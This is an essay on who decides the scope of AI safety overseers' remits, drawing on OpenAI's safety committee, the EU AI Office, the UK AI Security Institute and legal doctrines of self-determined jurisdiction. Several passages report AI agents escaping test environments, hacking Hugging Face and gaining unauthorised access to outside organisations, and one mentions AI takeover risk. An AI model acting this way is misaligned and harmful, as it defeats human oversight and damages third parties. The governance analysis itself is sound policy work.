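# Who decides the boundaries of an AI safety overseer's own jurisdiction

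## What an overseer's remit consists of

An AI safety overseer is a body whose job is to check the safety of AI systems or of the companies that develop them. Some overseers are committees of a company's own board. Others are public regulators, or government institutes that test AI models and advise on what they find. Most are a few years old. Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes in November 2023, and the European Union adopted its AI Act, under which it regulates the companies behind the most powerful models, in 2024.

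An overseer's remit, or jurisdiction, is everything it may examine and act on. Every remit has limits, and AI changes quickly enough that unclear cases keep arising. Someone then has to decide whether the remit covers them. That may be the overseer itself, the company under scrutiny, a minister or a court, and the decision can determine whether anyone examines the matter at all.

### Three kinds of overseer

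In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), together with the full board, authority to delay a model's release until the company addresses safety concerns. This is a strong power, but it covers only OpenAI's products, and the committee cannot fine anyone.

The European Union's AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out its powers as a sequence. The Office can demand documents (Article 91 of the AI Act). If those do not settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary (Article 92). It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). These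 powers are backed by fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the preferred tool and the formal powers as a fallback.

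Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, can only test and advise. It examines leading models before and after launch, and gets early access by working with the companies. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued for such a body on the grounds that developers' own safety research follows no common standard, and that only governments hold the sensitive knowledge that national security tests require. Neither reason calls for a power to punish, and the early institutes did not get one. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists the absence of regulatory powers among the defining features of the British, American and Japanese institutes.

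Purpose-built AI bodies rarely have enforcement powers. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) surveyed twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China and found 31 bodies that governments had created or proposed specifically for AI. Four have enforcement powers: the AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill.

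### The five parts of a remit

An overseer's remit sets out which risks, systems, stages of a system's life and organisations it covers, and what powers it has. The overseer can use those powers only when the risk, system, stage and organisation are all covered. For example, it cannot act on a grave risk that arises at a stage outside its remit, even if the remit covers the company and the model.

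Overseers use the word "safety" to cover very different lists of risks. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, said in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential threats. Government institutes tend to have shorter lists. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) objects that their design confines them to a few dangers of the most advanced models, such as biological and cyber risks and loss of control, while the systems that allocate welfare or score children's risk escape scrutiny. Araujo and colleagues give the case for a narrow remit, arguing that agencies that already know a sector can handle AI's effects there, while the most advanced models develop so fast that they need their own body. That is a fair argument where a competent agency exists.

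A company usually lists the risks in a safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tracks and what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI calls its main one the Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53, a 2025 California law, if it breaks the framework it published to comply with that law. OpenAI therefore helps determine what the state can punish when it writes that framework.

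Many remits limit the systems they cover to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, so the category is commonly defined by either a description or a numerical threshold. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023, described models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones at the time. Under SB 53, a model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A threshold like this is easier to check, but it becomes outdated because later developers may get the same capability from less computation. A description still applies as the technology changes, though it leaves more room for argument. Of the seventeen jurisdictions in the survey by Schwab and colleagues that define general-purpose AI, only the European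 Union and South Korea include a numerical threshold.

People most easily overlook which stages of a model's development and release a remit covers. A developer trains a model, tests it, often lets its own staff use it, and may then release it. Laws and company documents mark these stages with words such as "deploy", "release" and "place on the market", which do not all mean the same thing. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Under that definition, use by the developer's own employees is not deployment, although both laws attach some separate duties to it.

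Organisations can fall outside a remit because of what they are or where they are. The SSC oversees one company and the affiliates that company controls. The AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that bring their models or systems to the European market. Several financial regulators have issued rules on AI, but each can apply them only to the firms it licenses.

An overseer's powers can range from asking questions and running tests to ordering changes, imposing fines and stopping a release. Powers alone are a poor basis for ranking overseers, because a body that can impose heavy fines but covers only a narrow list of risks may have less effect on a given danger than an adviser who is allowed to look into anything.

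### Who writes, interprets, amends and reviews

The claim that an overseer "sets its own boundaries" is ambiguous because it covers four separate questions: who writes the remit, who interprets it in doubtful cases, who can amend it, and who, if anyone, can review and overturn an interpretation.

One authority may hold several of these roles. Ministers created the British institute without legislation, and they can redirect it the same way. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), its mandate shifted twice in fifteen months. Elsewhere, a legislature writes most of the remit and leaves the rest to another authority. South Korea's AI law exempts systems that serve only national defence or security, but those systems are specified by presidential decree. The executive can therefore change the scope of the exemption without going back to parliament.

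Interpretation is the role that outsiders are least likely to notice, since it seldom takes the form of a ruling. An official decides not to open a file, or a company's lawyer decides that a duty does not apply. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to review their risk assessments before they deploy a frontier model or use it "extensively" inside the company. As Kwon and Casper observe, neither law defines "extensively", and the developer is the first to decide whether its own use counts as extensive. Similarly, OpenAI's committee has an approval right over matters of "safety and security", but OpenAI has not published how it interprets those words.

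### An invented case: the model that nobody released

Suppose a company's board sets up a safety committee to review "all model releases". In March the company finishes training a new model. Tests show that the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and exploit them without help. The company plans no release before autumn, but two thousand of its engineers immediately start using the model to write code and run experiments on the company's servers. A committee member asks for the test results. The company's lawyer replies that the model hasn't been released, so the committee has nothing to review yet.

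The lawyer has the better argument on the wording. It holds however dangerous the model is, because a model twice as good at breaking into computers is still one that the company has not released. If the company gives even one outside customer access, the committee immediately has jurisdiction, and this would be true of a harmless model too. The company also wants to release a new voice for its existing chatbot that week, and that release does go before the committee.

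The rule does more damage if release is a poor proxy for danger, as Kwon and Casper argue it is for the most advanced systems. Release does add risk, because it puts a model in the hands of strangers, while a company knows its employees and controls their working environment. But companies often run internal versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and may let them change code or launch training runs, which no outside customer could do. Internal use can also last a long time. Pistillo (2025) records in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did.

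In the invented company, the board wrote the remit and the lawyer interpreted it. Nobody could review the lawyer's interpretation, but the board could amend the remit at its next meeting by adding the words "and internal use". Using "deploy" instead of "release" in the remit might have helped, because "deploy" is easier to read as covering internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how to govern internal deployment, found that most uses of "deploy" could mean more than public release, and that some definitions expressly include internal use.

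A similar real dispute came to light in October 2026. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and a model from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Union was investigating both companies, and raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), lawyers replied that the Act's research exemption covers testing.

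The lawyers can cite Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development activity that takes place before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo argues that the Act covers most internal use, but accepts that testing before any such use arguably lies outside it. Pistillo also distinguishes whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company from what a provider must do before releasing a model that the Act does cover, two questions that the dispute tends to conflate. For a covered model, the duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks applies throughout the model's life, including development. Much may therefore depend on whether the models in these incidents were already covered or became so later, regardless of how much harm the hacking did. The AI Office has, in effect, given the first interpretation by sending its requests. The European courts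 could review that interpretation if a company challenged a formal decision, and only the EU's legislature could rewrite the exemption.

### The remit on paper and the remit in practice

An overseer may have clear authority over a matter and still never examine it, usually because it lacks staff, access or money. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) accounts for this by scoring an oversight body's mandate, legal authority and resources separately, so that a country cannot make up for an unstaffed office with a well-drafted statute.

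The AI Office has some of the widest formal powers, but Christoph judges it "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate", with a small unit for the most powerful models and few qualified outside evaluators to call on. The SSC consists of part-time board members. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI, found no public evidence that the committee has dedicated staff, though this is weak evidence that it has none. The coalition also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. A committee that meets part-time and relies on the company for its information will mostly see what the company chooses to show it.

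Funding and staffing vary a good deal even among bodies with the same job. Araujo and colleagues reported that in 2024 the British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while its American counterpart had $10 million and about a dozen staff.

Access is a harder problem, because an overseer with money and expertise can still fail without it. The British institute depends on the companies' consent, which they can withdraw. So far they have allowed a lot of testing. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that in July 2026 the institute ran 122 cyber tests on agents powered by Anthropic and OpenAI models and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, nonetheless wants a regulator that can compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says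 top research group* (2026). The minister responsible has defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law.

Legal powers do not always solve the problem either. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem with internal models. To show that a model is within its remit, a regulator may need to know how much computation went into it, what it can do and how the company uses it. But the regulator can often compel the company to disclose those facts only after showing that the model is within its remit. It can learn about a released model from users, outside researchers and the press, but may not know that an internal model exists. New York's RAISE Act solves part of this problem by requiring large developers to register, so the regulator knows which companies to ask, but not which models to ask about.

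An overseer can also have more power in practice than its written remit gives it. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the SSC had formally requested a delay twice, but that many other times its requests for more information had delayed a model without any formal step. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey".

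## The power to rule on one's own jurisdiction

The AI Office could send its formal requests about the hacking incidents without first asking a court whether the AI Act covered them. Lawyers call this competence-competence, a body's power to rule on the extent of its own jurisdiction. The principle comes from the law of courts and arbitral tribunals. US judges spent forty years arguing over a closely related principle in cases about how far government agencies may interpret the statutes that give them their powers.

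### First and final rulings

The puzzle is clearest in arbitration, because an arbitrator has power over a dispute only if the parties agreed to arbitrate it. Suppose a bank takes a borrower to arbitration over an unpaid loan, and the borrower says somebody forged the arbitration clause. The law professor William Park points out in *Determining Arbitral Jurisdiction* that if the clause is a forgery, the person hearing the claim is not an arbitrator. That person would then seem to have no authority to rule on either the forgery or the loan.

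*Competence-Competence* (Jones, 2009) explains how the law avoids this circularity. The arbitrator's power to rule on the forgery claim comes from a country's arbitration law, not from the disputed agreement. Legislatures grant this power because, without it, a party who wanted to escape a genuine agreement could halt the case by denying that the agreement existed.

Many countries have adopted Article 16 of the Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, a template statute drafted by UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission. Under Article 16, a tribunal "may rule on its own jurisdiction", including whether the arbitration agreement exists or is valid. A party that objects must normally do so by the time it submits its defence. If the tribunal decides at the outset that it has jurisdiction, either party has thirty days to ask a court to decide the question, and neither party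 can appeal the court's decision. The tribunal may continue with the case while the request is pending.

Article 16 therefore lets the tribunal rule first on whether a matter is within its remit. If the case reaches the court, the court makes the final ruling, which no one can overturn. In *The Arbitrator's Jurisdiction to Determine Jurisdiction*, Park (2007) warns against reading "the tribunal may rule on its own jurisdiction" as a grant of both powers, because the principle does not settle who ultimately decides, when judges should step in, or whether an arbitrator's ruling on the arbitrator's own authority should ever be final.

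Countries differ on when courts should review an arbitrator's jurisdiction. According to Jones, US courts may examine the validity of an arbitration agreement immediately, while French courts generally wait until the arbitrator has made an award. Early review spares people a long proceeding before a body that had no authority over them, but it helps anyone who wants to cause delay. AI regulators face the same trade-off. If a company can challenge a regulator's jurisdiction in court before handing over any documents, the regulator may not see them until the company has replaced the model in question.

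The parties can sometimes agree to let the arbitrator's ruling stand. In *First Options v. Kaplan* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that courts should decide for themselves what an arbitration agreement covers. But as Park (1996) notes with some concern, the Court suggested that the parties may submit that question to the arbitrator, in which case judges must give the answer "considerable leeway".

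Under Article 36(6) of its Statute, the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, settles any dispute over its own jurisdiction. Article 60 makes its judgments final and without appeal. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the Court held that a state cannot weaken such a ruling by announcing that it "reserves its rights", as the World Court Digest's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* records. A state that cannot overturn the Court's ruling can still narrow the Court's jurisdiction over it, as the United States had meanwhile done by withdrawing its general acceptance of that jurisdiction for future cases.

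### A tribunal that examined its own creation

In 1993 the UN Security Council set up the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Duško Tadić, the first defendant to stand trial there, argued that the Council had no power to create a court, so the court had no power to try him. The trial judges refused to consider the argument. They accepted that they could rule on the time, place and nature of the alleged crimes, but held that they could not rule on whether the tribunal had been lawfully created, because the Council had not set them up to scrutinise its decisions.

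The appeals judges disagreed. In the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995), they reasoned that jurisdiction means a legitimate power to state the law, and that a tribunal without a valid foundation would have no such power over anyone. In their view, competence-competence is part of what it means to be a court, so a court has it even if its founding document doesn't mention it, and only an express provision could take it away. They added that international law has no integrated system of courts that could divide such questions among themselves, so each tribunal must be able to answer them itself.

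The judges then found that their tribunal was lawful. The UN Charter lets the Security Council take measures short of armed force to restore peace. The Charter's list of these measures does not mention courts, but the list only gives examples.

The judges had an obvious interest in this answer, since the opposite one would have abolished their court. That doesn't make it wrong, and they claimed the power to examine the Council's decision only as far as they needed to establish their jurisdiction over the case. Li (1995), one of the judges, agreed in *Separate Opinion of Judge Li on the Defence Motion* that the appeal should fail, but argued that competence-competence lets a tribunal determine its own jurisdiction, not the validity of the decision that created it. Li called the review "ultra vires and unlawful", meaning that it was against the law and beyond the tribunal's legal powers.

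Later practice moved towards Li's position. In the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Decision on the Defence Appeals Against the Trial Chamber's Decision* (2012), a majority held that the tribunal could not review the Security Council resolution that had created it. The decision also records that the Yugoslavia tribunal's rules were amended after Tadić to define challenges to jurisdiction narrowly, and that the tribunal then rejected challenges outside that definition. The Yugoslavia tribunal's judges adopt its rules, so they had first widened their power to rule on their own jurisdiction and later narrowed it, and no outside body made either decision.

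### The case against judging one's own power

The objection to competence-competence rests on an old principle, that nobody should be judge in their own cause. Applied to an overseer, the argument runs as follows:

1. An overseer has only the power that someone entitled to grant it has granted.
2. The wording of the grant leaves some cases unclear.
3. Whoever settles the unclear cases decides, in practice, how far the power extends.
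4. The overseer has a stake in how far its power extends.
5. Nobody should decide a matter in which they have a stake.

It follows that an overseer should not decide how far its own power extends.

People who make this argument usually have in mind a body that overreaches, since a larger remit brings staff, money and influence. But an overseer can also benefit from reading its remit narrowly, which saves work, avoids conflict with powerful companies and reduces the blame if something goes wrong. If the overseer is a committee of the company's own board, a narrow reading may also protect a product launch.

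The argument for letting an overseer rule on its own jurisdiction is that someone has to rule first. If the overseer had to wait for an outside body to confirm its jurisdiction, any company could stop it by objecting. The company could also dispute the outside body's jurisdiction, and a third body would then have to rule on that. These disputes could continue forever unless some body's ruling on its own power were allowed to stand.

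I think the reply succeeds against the claim that an overseer may never rule on its own remit. It does not show that the overseer should have the last word when an independent body can review it. Jones describes the usual compromise in arbitration, in which the tribunal's ruling is provisional and a court can reopen it. The highest court in a legal system has no court above it, so the remaining checks are a written law and a legislature that can change it.

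Even a provisional ruling can matter a great deal. Many first rulings will go unreviewed, and so be final in practice, because review takes time and money.

### Who has the last word on a US agency's powers

Congress creates federal agencies by statute and often describes their powers in vague terms. From 1984 to 2024, courts handled this vagueness under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, after the case that established it. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) describes the doctrine's two steps. A court first asked whether the statute clearly settled the question and, if so, applied the statute. If the statute was ambiguous or did not address the question, the court had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency, even one the court would not have chosen.

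The doctrine assumed that when Congress left a statute ambiguous, it meant the agency to fill the gap. Its supporters added that agencies know their subject better than judges do and are politically accountable. Deference didn't always favour more regulation. Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin explain in *After Chevron* that the original case upheld an interpretation by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that made it easier for companies to modify their plants without a permit.

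The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested the doctrine's limits in 1996, when it claimed jurisdiction over cigarettes on the grounds that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. The statute defined drugs broadly enough to make this plausible. But the FDA had told Congress for decades that it had no such power, and Congress had passed several tobacco laws on that understanding. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. The majority accepted that tobacco was perhaps the greatest single threat to public health in the country, but held that Congress had not given the FDA power to regulate it and would not have delegated a decision of such economic and political importance by implication.

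The Court's ruling kept the FDA within its remit, but it also left the national drug regulator unable to regulate cigarettes for nine years, until Congress gave the agency authority over tobacco in 2009.

Armstrong (2004), in *Chevron Deference and Agency Self-Interest*, used the tobacco case as an example of an agency trying to expand into an area where it had previously disclaimed jurisdiction. Armstrong argued that courts should not defer to an interpretation that serves the agency's own interest, whether it enlarges the agency's jurisdiction or frees the agency from a contract. In Armstrong's view, deference in such cases makes the agency the judge in its own case, and the court must rely on the agency's stated reasons when there is cause to doubt that they are the real ones. Deference also lets the government change the rules to its own advantage, which private parties cannot do, and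 this damages public confidence in the government's fairness. Armstrong wanted judges to decide these questions afresh and give the agency's view only as much weight as its reasoning justified. Armstrong disclosed having represented plaintiffs in two of the cases cited, and acknowledged that this work had doubtless influenced the opinions in the article.

One difficulty with this proposal is that almost any interpretation affects an agency's power. In the US Supreme Court's *City of Arlington, Tex. v. FCC* (2013), the majority made a similar point and refused to treat questions of jurisdiction separately. A federal law required local authorities to decide applications for wireless towers within a reasonable time. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) announced that this normally meant 90 days for some applications and 150 days for others. Two cities argued that the FCC had no authority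 to interpret the provision, and that a court should decide that question without deferring to the agency. The UC Davis School of Law describes this view as giving agencies deference about how to regulate, but not about "the who, what, where and when of regulatory power".

The Court ruled for the FCC by six votes to three. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, called the distinction between jurisdictional and other interpretations "a mirage", as quoted by SCOTUSblog. He reasoned that an agency exceeds what Congress permitted whether it acts improperly within its field or acts outside it, so a court need only ask whether the agency has stayed within the statute. Scalia also answered the worry that this lets agencies set the limits of their own power. An agency cannot cross a clear line drawn by Congress, and where the line is ambiguous, it "can go no further than the ambiguity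 will fairly allow", as quoted by the law firm Ogletree.

Scalia had a point that questions about an agency's jurisdiction are hard to distinguish from ordinary questions of interpretation. In the AI Office's dispute with OpenAI and Anthropic, asking whether the Office has jurisdiction over a model that escapes during testing sounds like a question about its power. But the answer is the same if one asks what "testing" means in Article 2(8), which sounds like ordinary interpretation.

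Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, joined by Justices Anthony Kennedy and Samuel Alito. Roberts argued that before a court defers to an agency's interpretation of a provision, it must decide for itself whether Congress gave the agency authority to interpret that provision. This test avoids much of Scalia's objection because it applies in every case, so no one has to separate jurisdictional interpretations from other kinds. The legal scholar Peter Strauss complained that the two opinions left only full deference or none on questions of authority, and that they had lost an older practice in which judges gave an agency's view substantial weight without having to follow it.

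Roberts's view prevailed eleven years later in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Fishing boat operators had challenged a federal agency's claim that it could make them pay for the observers it required on board. An appeals court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the agency. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* altogether by six to three, in an opinion by Roberts that relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires reviewing courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves, including when the question is how much power an agency has. They may still give weight to the agency's view, especially if it is longstanding and consistent. This is close to Armstrong's proposal, but it applies to every interpretation, so judges no longer need to identify the self-interested ones.

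After *Loper Bright*, US agencies still rule first on their own powers, but courts clearly rule last. In that case, the Supreme Court was also ruling on the power of courts, including its own. It based that power on a statute, which Congress could amend. However, Bamberger and colleagues read the opinion as suggesting that the Constitution would prevent Congress from taking legal review away from the courts.

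Agencies still have some influence over their own jurisdiction. Courts defer heavily to their findings of fact. If a future AI law covered models able to carry out serious cyberattacks, judges would decide what "serious" meant, but would probably accept a regulator's well-supported finding about what a given model could do. Congress can also expressly ask an agency to define a term. The Court gave the example of a law that lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission define "a substantial safety hazard". In such cases, a court sets the limits of the agency's power and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Hickman and Wildermuth conclude in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* that judges must now look for words that delegate power, rather than for ambiguity, as they did under *Chevron*. A legislature that wanted an AI regulator to decide what counts as "safety"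 could therefore say so in the statute.

### Which AI overseers an outside body can overrule

An outside body can usually overrule a regulator, as the European courts can overrule the AI Office. California's attorney general enforces SB 53 by filing lawsuits, so a judge has to accept that the law applies before a company pays a penalty. In those cases, state courts would follow California's own rules on deference, because *Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies.

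Government institutes mostly have no independent check on how they interpret their remits. No statute defines the remit of Britain's AI Security Institute, so a court would struggle to judge whether the institute had exceeded it, and companies have little reason to sue a body whose requests they can refuse. Ministers can overrule the institute, but they also control its remit, so they are hardly independent reviewers.

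Company committees have even less outside review. A board can correct its committee's interpretation, but the board belongs to the company that the committee oversees. Members of the public generally cannot ask a court to rule on whether the committee should have examined a model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may be a partial exception, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments about safety oversight when the company restructured in 2025. People disagree about who should have the final ruling over such bodies.

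Outside review also works better against overseers that claim too much jurisdiction than against those that claim too little. A company facing a fine has a reason to sue and can usually afford to. When an overseer wrongly decides that a matter is outside its remit, the company has no reason to complain, and the people at risk may never hear of the decision. Similarly, Article 16 of the Model Law lets a party go to court when a tribunal rules early that it has jurisdiction, but provides no such recourse when the tribunal rules that it has none.

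US law makes refusals hard to challenge too. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners had asked the FDA to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections. The agency replied that its jurisdiction was unclear and that it would not act in any case. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, though it left open what happens when an agency refuses only because it believes it lacks jurisdiction. Courts do sometimes correct statutory abnegation, an agency's claim to have less power than people had thought. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected the EPA's claim that it could not regulate greenhouse gases, but only after a group of states and other challengers sued.

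## Remits written inside AI companies

Companies publish little about what their own safety committees may examine. More is public about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) than about most, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated over its powers in 2025. Their agreements give the committee strong powers over "safety and security" but don't define the phrase.

### How OpenAI's committee got its powers

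OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, shortly after the company began training a new frontier model. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors led it, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior staff also joined, so six of the nine original members worked for the company they were supposed to check.

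The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. In September it recommended independent governance for safety and security, among other changes, and the board made it an independent oversight committee. The committee, which had included Altman, the chief executive, thus helped to write its own new remit. Altman's departure from the committee made the outcome less self-serving. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair of the committee, which had four directors.

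The committee gained the power to delay releases and to approve the company's safety framework, but OpenAI's public description of the committee's remit became narrower. In May the committee was to advise on safety decisions for "projects and operations". In September OpenAI described the committee's job as overseeing the processes that guide "model development and deployment". A government contract or a new data centre fits the May wording more easily. The change may mean little, since the September description also included the words "among other things".

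In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have run charitable programmes in fields such as health care and education, with no stated role in AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, pressed for a different plan. In October 2025 they accepted one that made the business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and kept the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

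The phrase "safety and security" matters much more under this structure. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's charitable mission used to take priority over profit in all decisions, but now does so only in decisions about safety and security. Whoever interprets the phrase therefore also decides when directors may consider profit. The coalition regretted that the priority does not explicitly cover other decisions where money and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

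### What the California memorandum covers

Four paragraphs of the memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General's Office (2025) contain most of the committee's remit.

Paragraph 8 requires the directors of the for-profit company to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The paragraph does not define safety and security issues, but it includes among them everything that SSC members do and decide in that role.

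The nonprofit is also a stockholder, with 26 percent of the company at the restructuring and a right to more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this right could bias the committee towards fast releases. Paragraph 8 appears to forbid directors from considering that gain, although a director could argue that money for the nonprofit's charitable work serves the mission.

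Paragraph 9 keeps the SSC within the nonprofit, with the powers the nonprofit's board gave it in a written consent of 15 September 2024. The memorandum quotes only one of these powers, "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and its controlled affiliates when developing and deploying models. The nonprofit and the company must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security, in line with earlier practice.

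Under paragraph 11, the committee can require measures to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds. This protection is important because OpenAI writes those thresholds and could otherwise weaken the committee by raising them.

However, release is the only thing paragraph 11 expressly lets the committee halt. It is unclear whether the committee could stop a training run, or an internal test like the one that led to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. "Mitigation measures" is broad enough to include such an order, and paragraph 9 covers development. But a company lawyer could reply that the words "up to and including halting the release" make halting a release the most the committee may do.

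In paragraph 12, OpenAI promises to keep reducing risks to "teens and others". The paragraph doesn't mention the committee, so reducing these risks could be one of the safety issues that the committee oversees or a separate duty for managers. Kolter takes the broader view, telling O'Brien (2025) in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* that safety work should address, among other things, the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. A later chair could disagree without anyone amending the memorandum.

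Delaware obtained nearly the same commitments, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The main change is that OpenAI has now promised two outside authorities that the committee will keep those powers.

### Whether the remit is circular

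Paragraphs 8 and 9 of the memorandum depend on each other:

1. The committee has a right of approval over company actions that relate to safety and security.
2. Whatever the committee decides in its official role counts as a safety and security issue.

The committee's remit depends on what "safety and security" means, which in turn depends partly on what the committee decides. Very different remits can therefore satisfy both rules. If the committee deals only with dangerous capabilities in models that are about to be released, all its decisions concern safety and security, and neither rule shows that it has missed anything. It would also follow both rules if it reviewed military contracts and the treatment of safety staff as well, because its rulings would make those safety and security issues.

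The definition is not completely circular, though. Paragraph 8 uses the word "including", so the committee's decisions are only some of the safety and security issues, and a court could give that phrase its ordinary meaning for the rest. The committee also has to be acting in its official role, so it could not bring the office lease under the mission-only rule just by voting on it. Paragraph 9 ties the approval right to the 2024 consent, OpenAI's earlier practice and the quoted passage about model development and deployment. These could settle many doubtful cases for someone with access to them, but OpenAI has not published the consent, and outsiders know little about the earlier practice.

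An assertive committee gains from the ambiguity, because it can bring a doubtful matter under the mission-only rule by taking it up, and the company has no equally simple way to remove it. If the committee is passive, the company benefits, because managers can treat the same matter as ordinary business. Strictly speaking, directors must ignore profit on any safety issue, even if the committee has not acted, but in a doubtful case they would first have to decide for themselves that it was a safety issue.

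Paragraph 10 helps the committee somewhat by letting its chair, Kolter, attend every meeting of the company's board and receive the information the board regularly gets. He should learn of any major contract or release that the board discusses, but many safety decisions never reach the board. Not For Private Gain reports that in June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face attack came to light, OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test and advised that there was no need to stop it. A chair who relied on board papers could easily have missed that.

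### How the committee has used its powers

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The two formal requests for delay became public six months later, when Kolter had to testify in *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's direction. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter also testified that the company had not pushed back.

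This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers. It is weak evidence of how broadly the committee reads its remit, because the models and risks involved are not public and releases fall most clearly within that remit. The lack of pushback could mean OpenAI accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything the company badly wanted to refuse.

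Neither the 2024 consent nor the approval-right contract is public. OpenAI must give the contract to California's attorney general. Not For Private Gain presumes that it has done so, but notes that the company has revealed nothing about the contract, including whether it is still in force.

OpenAI's annual report on its mission would be an obvious place to explain the committee's scope. The memorandum requires a report at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published it by September, when Not For Private Gain asked the company to use the report to define "safety and security", disclose the contract's wording and list the committee's interventions. The memorandum only requires the report to show progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could comply without doing any of this.

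Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC in September 2026. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the committee oversees "risk management at OpenAI", which is wider than reviewing releases, though one member's view does not bind the others. Christiano's main concern is that AI systems will soon take over AI research and accelerate it until people lose control, a risk Christiano put at 15 percent over three years. Much of that research would happen inside the company before any release, so a committee that waited for releases could be too late.

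### Two doubtful cases

Not For Private Gain has also asked whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and the answer is not public. The case for review is that supplying a model to the armed forces is a form of deployment where mistakes could be very serious. On the other hand, choosing customers is normally a commercial decision, and the committee may already have reviewed the same model for general release. The classification matters because OpenAI's directors had to ignore the revenue when considering the contract if it was a safety and security issue.

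A sensible division might give the committee authority over the contract's safeguards and permitted uses but let management choose the customer. The published parts of the memorandum neither require nor rule out this division.

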